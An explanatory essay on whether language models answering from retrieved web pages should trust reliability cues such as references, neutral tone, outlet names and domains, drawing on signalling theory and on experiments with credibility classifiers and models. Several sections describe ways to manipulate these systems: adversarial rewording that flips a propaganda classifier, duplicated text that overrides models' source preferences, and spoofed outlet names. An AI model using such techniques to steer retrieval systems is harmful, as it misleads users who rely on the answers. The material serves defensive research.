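# Should language models trust reliability cues that are cheap to fake?

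## What is a reliability cue, and when is it cheap to fake?

Many chatbots and AI search tools look things up before they answer. They fetch passages from web pages and add them to the input of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the passages, or retrieved text, are inevitably wrong.

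A reliability cue is a visible feature of a page or its source that readers take as a sign that the page's claims are true, such as a list of references or a university's web address. Reliable sources tend to have these features, but unreliable publishers can often display them too. A cue is cheap to fake when an unreliable publisher can display it with about as little effort as a reliable one. A costly cue is much harder for an unreliable publisher to acquire than for a reliable one. Manipulators, meaning people who publish text to change a model's answer, have a reason to use cheap cues.

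### How a model ends up choosing between pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a small version of such a system to study disagreement between sources. They took contentious yes-or-no questions and had a model write a statement for each side, for instance that aspartame, the artificial sweetener, is safe and that it is harmful. They searched Google for each statement and kept the top twenty results. Software reduced each page to raw text and slid a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) along it, while a second model scored how close each window was in meaning to the question. The language model received only the best-scoring window, without the page's pictures, layout, web address, date or headings.

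For the question "is aspartame linked to cancer", one passage came from Medical News Today. It reported a large observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among heavy users of sweeteners, and it quoted a biology professor at Boston College who had no part in the study. The opposing passage came from a Reuters report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", but it focused on the objections. Trade bodies for sweeteners and soft drinks attacked the agency's review, and regulators around the world had authorised the product. Both passages therefore contain figures and authorities. Wan and colleagues told their models to answer Yes or No from the supplied text alone, so the models had to side with one passage on some basis.

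A human reader has more to go on than a model does. According to the credibility research that Wan and colleagues review, people check facts elsewhere, consider who is speaking, compare the claim with what they already believe and examine its logic. They also look at the design of the page. A model has beliefs of a sort from its training, but retrieval is most useful where that knowledge is missing or outdated. Earlier studies covered in the same review also found that models largely go along with retrieved text that contradicts what they learned.

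The search step offers little protection. A standard system ranks passages by their similarity to the query, so a plausible falsehood on the right topic ranks as well as the truth. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this design treats every document as equally valid, whatever its origin.

Reporting that the sources disagree is often the right answer, but the model still has to judge which sources deserve a mention. A dispute between two authoritative references is different from one between a reference work and a conspiracy site. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, counts both kinds of dispute alike, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper tested a quick remedy in which a model rated the trustworthiness of each document and then rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions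 that invite common misconceptions. This lightweight first attempt barely raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Four kinds of cue

It helps to sort the cues by who controls them. Some are in the text itself: references, statistics, a neutral tone, technical vocabulary, the name of an expert. The publisher writes the text and so controls all of these, and anyone with a chatbot can now add the whole set to a weak page in a minute or so. They are also the cues most likely to get through the stripping and cutting that Wan and colleagues describe. (Not always intact, though. A window of 512 tokens from the middle of an article will usually leave out the bibliography at the end.)

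Other cues belong to the host, meaning the domain and the institution behind it. *Source-Aware Reranking* uses such a cue. It gives each document a reliability prior based on its source type and multiplies the similarity score by that prior. In an invented example, a passage with a similarity of 0.8 from a source type rated 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a passage with a similarity of 0.6 from a type rated 0.9, which scores 0.54. An optional step passes some of the reliability signal on to documents that are close in meaning. The method assumes that source type identifies the bad documents, and the paper limits its conclusions to that case. Those conclusions don't cover a manipulator who gets a page onto a well-rated type of site. The ending of a web address is also a coarse cue. One version of Wan and colleagues' dataset has 527 passages from .com addresses and 116 from .gov and .edu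 addresses combined, and ".com" gives a reader almost no information about reliability.

Other cues are supposed to come from people other than the publisher: links to the page, ratings, and corroboration, which is when separate sources make the same claim. The publisher may still write these under another name.

The remaining kind of cue is one that a reader can check, and the standard example is a reference. An unchecked reference is a very weak cue because it is just more text. It becomes a fairly strong one if a model opens the source and confirms that it exists and supports the sentence, since a manipulator can't bring that about merely by typing a citation. The models in the aspartame test had no way to check references.

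### What one cue is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a single cue should move a reader. Write R for "the page is reliable", U for "the page is unreliable" and C for "the page shows the cue":

$$P(R \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C \mid R)\,P(R) + P(C \mid U)\,P(U)}$$

Suppose that half of all pages on a topic are reliable, and that 60% of the reliable pages and 20% of the unreliable ones give references. Out of 100 pages, 30 of the 50 reliable pages and 10 of the 50 unreliable pages have references. A reader who sees references should therefore put the chance that the page is reliable at 30 out of 40, or 75%.

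The number doing the work is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. This is the likelihood ratio: how much more often the cue appears on reliable pages than on unreliable ones. In terms of odds the rule is one multiplication,

$$\text{odds after seeing the cue} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

so even odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. A ratio of 1 tells the reader nothing, and it makes no difference how common the cue is on good pages. If 95% of reliable pages have a tidy layout and 95% of unreliable pages do too, the layout is worthless as evidence.

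The conclusion a cue supports depends on how common reliable pages are. On a topic where only one page in ten is reliable, the odds start at 1 to 9, references raise them to 3 to 9, and the chance that the page is reliable is still only 25%. A missing cue is also informative. In the example, 40% of reliable pages and 80% of unreliable ones lack references, a ratio of one half, so the absence of references lowers an even chance of reliability to 33%. Honest publishers who never use footnotes are marked down in the same way.

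If two cues each have a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 9, which would raise an even chance that a page is reliable to 90%. This is valid only if the cues occur independently among reliable pages and among unreliable ones. References and technical vocabulary tend to appear together, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the same evidence twice. If a manipulator added both in one edit, the second provides almost no evidence beyond the first.

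The reasoning so far assumes that the 60% and the 20% are fixed, like the frequency of a symptom among the sick and the healthy. But publishers notice what earns belief, and the ratio moves towards 1 as more of the unreliable ones add references for that reason. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) introduces this problem with examples including websites that adjust their text and metadata to suit a search engine.

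### What keeps a signal honest

Signalling theory, which developed separately in economics and biology, deals with what keeps a cue informative when people have a reason to fake it. Its founding text in economics, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about employers who cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be and have to go by visible attributes. It divides these into indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot alter, and signals, such as education, which the applicant can alter by spending money, time or effort. On a web page, nearly everything is a signal in this sense.

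Spence's main example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Schooling doesn't make either group more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everybody else. With that schooling, a weaker worker nets 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is above 1, and a stronger worker nets 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So for any *y\** between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the schooling. At 1.5, for example, a weaker worker would net 0.5 with schooling and a stronger worker 1.25, while either would get 1 without it. Schooling then separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's experience confirms the belief it used to set the wages.

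If 1.5 units of schooling instead cost everybody 0.75, both groups would gain by getting it, so both would, and the certificate would no longer separate them. For Spence, a signal can last only if it costs less for people with more ability. A reference list that nobody checks fails this test almost completely, since pasting one under a false article takes about as long as pasting one under a true one.

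Whether a cue is cheap to fake also depends on how much the faker stands to gain. If the higher wage in the example rises to 3, a requirement of 1.5 stops working, because the weaker worker now nets 1.5 by meeting it. Similarly, a web domain that no hobbyist would pay for may be a trivial expense for a company selling a drug.

A signal can be honest without being a burden to its sender. Biologists long thought otherwise, reasoning that a peacock's tail is convincing because it is such a burden. HUN-REN's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, an account from a Hungarian research network, reports that more and more studies have found honest signals that burden their senders little or not at all. In these cases, honesty depends on whether faking the signal would leave the faker worse off overall. A cue on a web page can therefore be informative even if it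 places no burden on honest publishers.

*Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2008) applies signaling theory to social network sites. An assessment signal is one that a sender can produce only by having the quality in question, as when a person shows strength by lifting a 500-pound weight. A conventional signal is tied to its meaning only by custom, so a 62-year-old can enter 24 as their age in an online profile as easily as 62. Most cues in the text of a page, including neutral tone and expert vocabulary, are conventional signals. Even a signal that is hard to fake is evidence only of the quality needed to produce it. An expensive car proves that its owner has money but not that the owner has other good qualities, and a well-designed website shows that somebody could pay a designer but not that its content is reliable.

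Conventional signals can still work when somebody punishes abuse. Anyone can buy a siren and drive through traffic with it, but the law deters most people. Similarly, a link between members of a network is generally better evidence when they risk more by making it carelessly. Donath contrasts Orkut, where requesting a connection took one click, with aSmallWorld, which could banish members after a few declined requests. A link on aSmallWorld was therefore better evidence of a real acquaintance. Donath also warns that, with enough motivation, people manage to fake nearly everything.

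Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, uses "cue" for anything from which an observer can infer a hidden quality and reserves "signal" for features that are meant to inform. For example, mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide in their breath, which is a cue but not a signal because people don't exhale it to inform mosquitoes. A neutral tone may likewise begin as a by-product of careful writing and become a signal when someone adopts it to seem careful, though it looks the same in both cases.

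The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta build their account of trust around this difficulty. Cook, in *Trust in Society* (2001), sets out their distinction between a primary problem, whether to trust a person to do something, and a secondary one, whether to trust the signs that the person is trustworthy. They observe that benevolent uncles smile, and that wicked uncles smile too in order to seem benevolent. They call the wicked uncle a mimic, someone who deliberately displays the sign of a quality he lacks. Faking a cue on a web page is mimicry in this sense. Bacharach and Gambetta also count camouflage, in which a person hides the signs of a bad character, as mimicry. Much neutral tone is probably camouflage, because the writer only has to remove the exclamation marks and the sales pitch.

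*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimicry as a game in which mimics respond to detection and their targets adjust detection in response to mimicry. In this game, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. With moderately accurate detection, there may be little mimicry even when the stakes are very high. It is uncertain whether this carries over to the web, since a publisher whose faked cues a language model detects can put up another page.

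### Heed, ignore, or discount and check

Researchers disagree about whether language models should heed these cues as people do. Wan and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly disregarded references and neutral tone, and raised the possibility of changing how models learn to bring their judgements closer to human ones.

The opposite position is that a model should ignore any cue a manipulator can copy with no effort, because the manipulator could use it to steer the model. This worry is widely shared. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns that knowing what models are sensitive to could help someone steer them with misleading descriptions of sources. Ignoring the cues altogether goes further than that warning requires.

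A middle position is to use the cues but trust them less, or to check them first. Frankel and Kartik give a formal basis for trusting them less. In their model, a decision-maker does best by committing to rely on manipulable data less than the data would justify if taken at face value.

The aspartame passage attributes a statement to a Boston College professor. On the first view, the professor's name and post are a reason to side with the passage, and on the second they should make no difference. Someone who discounts such cues would give them a little weight, and someone who checks them would want to know whether the professor exists, holds that post and said those words.

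## How much do these cues say about a page's quality?

The worked example above used invented figures for how often reliable and unreliable pages give references. Real figures would require a large set of pages with the cues on each one recorded and its accuracy checked by some means other than appearance. Very few such sets exist. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, reviewed 175 papers on software that judges credibility from features of a text. They found very few collections in which people had marked individual cues as well as giving an overall verdict, and the two they name contain 40 and 50 news articles. Most researchers instead measure which cues make people believe a page, which is easier.

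### What people go by

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, had 2,684 people compare two live websites of the same type and choose the one they found more credible, with the option to explain why. The 100 sites covered ten fields, from health to travel. Coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic and found that 46.1% mentioned the site's look, 14.3% the accuracy of its information and 9.0% the tone of its writing. One man preferred a site in soothing green to one in jarring purple, though he admitted that this was superficial. In an earlier poll, people had said they cared about things like privacy policies, but fewer than 1% of the comments mentioned one.

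These percentages measure what people noticed, not how much a good design raises belief, since a comment could be positive or negative. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts rated the sites in their own fields. They cared much less about appearance and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information, which gives some reason to doubt the cue.

Kąkol and Nielek (2015), in *What Affects Web Credibility Perception?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the Content Credibility Corpus. It holds 15,750 evaluations of 5,543 archived web pages by 2,041 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters had to justify each score in at least 150 characters, and Kąkol and Nielek extracted 23 factors from these comments. Appearance mattered less than it had for Fogg's participants. Raters gave references, which aren't on Fogg's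 list, as a reason to believe a page, along with good writing, plenty of links and a .edu or .gov address. In an earlier Polish round of the project, one participant reasoned that a page with so much information had to be credible, and another gave credit for difficult words. A chatbot can easily fill a page with information and difficult words. Raters with less education or less experience of the internet also tended to give higher scores.

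Other studies in the survey by Srba and colleagues also found that references persuade readers. In one experiment, readers found news articles with explicit citations more credible. Another study compared 28 cues and found that links, publisher and author contributed most to people's judgements.

Much credibility software learns from ratings like these. The Microsoft Credibility collection, for example, consists of about 1,000 search results that people scored on a five-point scale, and several systems train on it or on the Content Credibility Corpus. In the same tradition, Wawer, Nielek and Wierzbicki predict a page's trustworthiness from its wording in *Predicting Webpage Credibility using Linguistic Features*. A high score from such a system means that people would probably believe the page, so if polish makes people trust a page more than they should, the software will reward polish too.

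### What goes with accuracy

Among the studies surveyed, Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Six annotators marked 16 features in 40 widely shared articles on subjects such as vaccines and climate science, and specialists scored each article's overall credibility from 1 to 5. Eight of the features concerned the content, including citations of studies, quotes from outside experts and tone. The team then removed features from a statistical model one at a time until only two useful predictors of the specialists' scores remained, a clickbait title and a slippery-slope argument. Citations, expert quotes and tone were among the features removed.

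This is weak evidence against references, since 40 articles are too few to reveal a moderate effect, but it doesn't support giving them much weight. The two features the first model kept both count against a page, and a manipulator can remove them in a minute by rewriting the headline and cutting a paragraph. A second model, for features around the text, kept the verdicts of earlier fact-checks and the number and placement of appeals to share or subscribe, but not the reputation of the works an article cites.

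Expert opinion, the benchmark in that study, isn't quite the same as accuracy. When Bhuiyan and colleagues collected more than 4,000 ratings of 50 climate articles, journalists disagreed with scientists because the two groups applied different standards.

Leite and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy by using news articles already labelled real or fake, from four collections covering politics and celebrity gossip. Older language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered one question per cue about each article, such as whether it made sensationalist claims. Of 19 cues, 12 were associated with whether an article was real or fake. A system that combined the answers did 38.3% better than a Llama 2 model that gave only a verdict, and reached 86.7% of the performance of the best classifier trained on labelled examples. When the test articles came from a different field than the training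 articles, the system did 63% better than the trained classifier.

That is the best available estimate of what a model would lose by ignoring such cues, and the loss isn't small. The value came from combining many cues, and no small group accounted for most of it. The value also varied by subject. Citing an expert helped to identify real entertainment news, while the credibility of the source mattered mainly in politics. However, fabricated news is an extreme case. A supplement company's slanted article is probably harder to tell from a sound one than an invented story about a film star is from a real one.

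Facts about the source can be stronger evidence than the text. On a set of short political statements and a set of posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, Wu and colleagues found that features of the content always predicted worse than features of the context, such as who was speaking and that person's record. Using both worked best. Ji and colleagues followed Weibo posts about climate change and genetically modified organisms from 2010 to 2020 and found that the content features held up from year to year. Account features such as gender and level of activity had no link with accuracy on climate change. This suggests that textual cues were fairly stable over the period, but the study covers only one network and two subjects, and it ends before ChatGPT.

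Most of the larger collections record either a verdict on accuracy or people's trust, with no human marking of individual cues:

| Collection | Size | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fogg and colleagues | 100 websites | Volunteers from the public |
| Content Credibility Corpus | 5,543 web pages | Paid online raters |
| Microsoft Credibility | About 1,000 search results | Human raters |
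| Zhang and colleagues | 40 articles | Subject specialists |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | 50 articles | Journalists, scientists and crowd workers |
| LIAR, the set of political statements | 12,800 short statements | The fact-checking site PolitiFact |

Only one dataset in the table has fact-checkers' verdicts, and it contains isolated statements with no reference lists or layout to examine. Nothing here gives a likelihood ratio for references on ordinary web pages.

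### What happens when someone edits the text

A cue can predict accuracy well in a fixed collection of texts and still fail once publishers respond to it. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) tested this by simulating a publisher who keeps rewording a text until the software accepts it. They attacked classifiers that spot hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, using about 400 texts per task. The attack programs looked for vulnerable places in each text and swapped characters or words there, while trying to preserve the meaning.

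A classifier assigned a 94.76% probability that a sentence praising the Trump administration's firmness with Russia was propaganda. An attack program tried 26 rewordings, and changing the first word from "Despite" to "Given" was enough to switch the classification to "not propaganda", with a probability of 54.65%. Attacks often worked better on larger models. They succeeded up to 27% more often on Google's GEMMA than on BERT, a much smaller and older language model.

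This kind of attack needs repeated access to the classifier, which a publisher may not have. Still, the result shows that a classifier can score well on ordinary text while its outputs depend on details that have little to do with credibility. The labels for hyperpartisan news encourage this because they record the outlet's overall bias, so a classifier learns how certain outlets write rather than whether a given article is right.

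Software that does look at evidence can have a similar problem. One common design receives a claim with the top ten Google News results for it, and is supposed to use the results to judge the claim. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) followed up on an earlier finding that such models do just as well without seeing the claim. They had BERT sort claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact into true, false and mixed, and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here averages performance over the three labels. BERT scored 0.295 with the claim and 0.298 without it on Snopes, and 0.282 with the claim and 0.320 without it on PolitiFact. Since it did at least as well without the claim, it must have been relying on something in the search results, and the researchers suspected emotion and style.

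Kelk and colleagues tested the suspicion by removing everything but nouns, verbs and adjectives from the text. The model's Snopes score with the claim then rose to 0.340, which was 0.046 better than without it, so the model was now using the claim. They conclude that it had been relying on style instead.

The results support this only in part. Keeping only three parts of speech left the score without the claim almost unchanged, at 0.294, which would be surprising if the discarded words had produced that score. Deleting only very common words did lower it, to 0.261. On PolitiFact, no treatment made the claim useful. The best scores on both sites came from a model that also received information about the intensity of the emotions in the text, so emotional language is probably related to truth. But an author can tone it down once it starts to count against a page.

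### After fluent prose became free

Nearly all the text in these studies predates chatbots. To see what AI search tools now cite, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 distinct sources from the answers. They ran the 19,154 sources whose text they could extract through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16% as AI-generated or likely to be. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

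The true share could well be higher, because Pangram missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, although it made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI-generated test passages. Nobody could confirm individually that the flagged sources were AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of them for a statement that AI had been used and found none.

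AI-generated text can be accurate, and some of the flagged sources were on government sites. The audit didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the 16% of sources it flagged were worse than the rest. Only 2.9% of the flagged sources came from the 25 domains that the four tools cited most. The flagged sources were spread over 1,754 domains, and about 84% of those domains had only one or two of them. On an obscure site, a model has little to judge except the text, and a fluent style no longer shows that a person put effort into it.

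In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) used job applications to measure how much value a written cue can lose when it becomes easy to fake. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the particular job, and removed the marks for tailoring if a worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that was better by one standard deviation (roughly, by a typical amount) improved the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, a similar improvement had the same effect as a price cut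 of $14.85.

Employers had good reason to lose interest in a proposal's score. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance, approximately, that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. The later sample showed no such link, although this result rests on only 1,659 hires. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good outcome almost as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower.

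Four of the nine scoring criteria were generic: clear English, a professional tone, mention of the right skills and evidence of experience. Even before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert couldn't detect that employers would pay anything for these. Employers valued tailoring, since a worker can polish one proposal and paste it into every application. By analogy, a neutral tone on a web page may never have been strong evidence of quality on its own. References chosen to support particular sentences are more like tailoring, so they were probably better evidence before language models could imitate them.

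To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found less harm in practice. It covered 5.8 million applications on the same platform during 2023, before and after the April launch of the platform's AI writing tool. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, but overall hiring, wages and job completion didn't noticeably change in the months studied. The correlation also weakened for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were which.

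Other studies measured smaller losses. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but that this didn't lead to more interviews because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. So the size of the loss depends on how much the reader relied on the part that AI can now write.

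Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to proposals within months of ChatGPT's release, and experienced employers made the largest change. Employers also gave more weight to workers' records on the platform, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. Employers eventually find out whether a hire was any good, but a language model that answers from search results usually gets no such feedback, so it will keep treating these cues as it was trained to unless its developers update it.

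## Which cues do language models follow when sources conflict?

Language models learn in training, rather than through explicit programming, how much a cue such as a reference list or a newspaper's name should change their trust in a page. Researchers therefore have to measure the weight of each cue by experiment. They give the model documents that contradict each other, record which one its answer follows, then change one feature and repeat the test.

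### Adding references and watching the answer

Wan and colleagues did this with 238 contentious questions and 2,208 paragraphs from the web. (Those counts are for Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta and one of five models in the test.) Each paragraph they scored met at least five paragraphs that gave the opposite answer. Every pair went to the model in both orders, because the order of documents affects what a model answers. The share of answers that agreed with a paragraph is its win-rate. For a paragraph that argues for Yes, the formula is

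$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\left[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *p*<sub>yes</sub> is the paragraph being scored, 𝒫<sub>q,no</sub> is the set of paragraphs that argue for No, and *f* is the model's answer given one paragraph from each side. 𝟙 is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 averages over the opposing paragraphs. For example, if the Medical News Today passage on aspartame is paired with ten opposing passages in both orders and nine of the 20 answers are Yes, its win-rate is 45%.

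To measure a cue's effect, the researchers had another model, Claude Instant, edit the paragraphs that argued for Yes, then recomputed the win-rates. Because even a pointless edit might move the answers a little, they also ran a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. If references raised the aspartame passage's win-rate from 45% to 55%, and "Thanks for reading!" raised it to 50%, the references would account for 5 points of the increase.

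By this measure, adding scientific references or more information to a paragraph, or rewriting it to sound objective or technical, left its win-rate about level with the control or below it. Edits that tied a paragraph more closely to the question raised its win-rate substantially. Beginning the page with "The following text is about the question:" and then repeating the question was enough, even though this adds no evidence. Among unedited paragraphs, win-rate was also unrelated to readability or vocabulary size, but in every model except GPT-4 it was strongly related to similarity in meaning to the question.

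"Relevance" covers several things here. One of the successful edits added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, and a plain answer may be easier than a hedged one for a model to use when it must answer Yes or No from the text. The instructions may have mattered too. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how far evidence shifts the opinions that models express, does not reuse these questions, because the wording of the prompts may strongly bias the answer.

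The researchers tested Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4, Claude Instant and two open models from 2023, Vicuna and WizardLM, all of which are now old. The models received no web addresses or headings, so they could not favor a source by name even if their training inclined them to. Later experiments restored the names and found that they mattered a great deal.

### Sources that do not exist

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 7,440 pairs of contradictory records about fictional people, buildings, events and the like. The records in each pair are equally plausible and differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers laid them out as plain tables so that writing style could not influence the answer.

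The researchers also invented the sources. A government source might be a fictional town's civil registry, and a newspaper might be the town's *Herald*. Social media users had names like @GrantedMortal7505, and ordinary people had names like Matthew Chen. For each pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first without source labels and then with them. If a label raises the probability of its answer from 50% to 62%, its effect is 12 percentage points.

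Every model favoured a record with a source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, the combined ranking put government first, newspapers next, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models were also more likely to favour sources with larger circulations or follower counts, while academic titles had only a weak effect. The ranking held when the models could reply that the question could not be answered. Most models seldom did so, although nothing in the records could settle the conflict.

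An invented registry has no record of accuracy, so the models trusted it only because of its label. Trusting the label is a reasonable rule of thumb, since real registries are usually more accurate about people's birthdays than strangers on social media are. But the label is just a few words in the model's input, and those words would be the same whether they came from the page's web address or from text that a manipulator typed.

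Real outlet names have similar effects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards, when the stories had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets. The larger models had strong favourites and largely agreed on them. In another test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports on 3,855 real events. Swapping the outlets' names between the reports noticeably changed which ones the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

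Some of this behaviour is sensible. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other results suggest that the models respond to how a source's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers point out that such gaps could help somebody impersonate a trusted source.

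The effect persists in models from 2026. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, on products, hotels and research papers retrieved from the web. They paired items that met the same requirements and swapped the displayed sources without changing the titles or descriptions. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 points more often when it was labelled with a source the model usually favoured than with one it usually avoided. The difference was 38.5 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. For research papers, it was about 14 points for both models.

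Choosing between two kettles is not the same as deciding which of two claims is true, so these figures don't transfer directly to conflicting sources. They do show that a name can outweigh the merits of what it is attached to. When one item met one requirement fewer than its rival, and the model selected only one of the two, the worse item won 68% of the time if it came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. With the sources the other way round, the worse item won 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians.)

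Song and colleagues also showed how a model can acquire such a habit. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products with invented source names, rewarding only the choice of the better product. When a particular name appeared on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the trained models chose that name 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When it appeared on the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 25–29% of the time, and when the split was even they showed no preference. Models probably learned to favour anything called a registry or a *Herald* in a similar way. If so, the preference reflects how closely such names were associated with good answers in the training data, before anyone had a reason to fake them to influence a model.

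### Repetition beats rank

Repetition easily overturns the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. When they set one table from a government source against two identical tables from different social media users, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the probabilities moved by 34 points on average.

Two witnesses might reasonably count for more than one, so the researchers tested the number of witnesses separately from the number of copies. When they attributed a single table to both users, the models still followed the government source, and the average shift was only 6 points. When they attributed both copies to the same user, which adds no witness, the shift was 30 points and all the models again followed the repeated version. The models were responding almost entirely to how often the text appeared. Anyone who can publish a claim on two pages, or twice on one page,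 can exploit this for free.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government and social media sources. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition between those sources from 33.2 points to 7.2.

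The method slightly weakened the model's response to labels in some cases. The model's preference for a government record over an unlabelled one fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method is also designed only to preserve the original ranking, so an invented registry keeps most of its advantage. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their setting. Duplicates are harder to remove on the web, where copies of a claim differ in wording.

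### Does following the name lead to better answers?

A preference for well-known names is useful only if well-known sources are right more often. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative sources and whether this makes their answers more accurate. They measured the authority of 10,000 web domains by PageRank, Google's original method for ranking pages, which scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how highly those pages score themselves. They asked five open models, the largest of which was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to rank the domains by authority.

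Qwen3-32B ranked domains well from their names alone. When it scored them in pairs, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). Adding text from the website lowered the correlation to 0.70. The drop was larger when a model scored a whole list at once, with Meta's Llama 3 8B falling from 0.66 to 0.27. The researchers suspect that several long extracts side by side draw the model towards surface features of the writing. Text did help when two domains had nearly equal PageRank. Qwen3-32B picked the higher one 37% of the time from the names alone and 73% of the time with the text as well.

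The team ran a similar test on 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, counting how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on each. The models did even better on players and films. But this count measures fame, and a film's fame is no reason to believe a claim that mentions it.

The third test is the most directly relevant to conflicting sources. The researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web documents for each, chosen to include domains with both high and low PageRank. A model scored the documents, and only the highest-scoring ones were used to write the answer. One version scored documents by relevance to the question, one by usefulness for answering it, and one by the authority of the web address, without using any of the document's text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when only one document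 was used.

| Model | All ten documents | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the models gained almost nothing from reading all ten documents. Choosing by relevance, the habit Wan and colleagues had identified, made four of the five models less accurate. Choosing by address helped all five, and Qwen3-14B answered 22 more of the 120 questions correctly.

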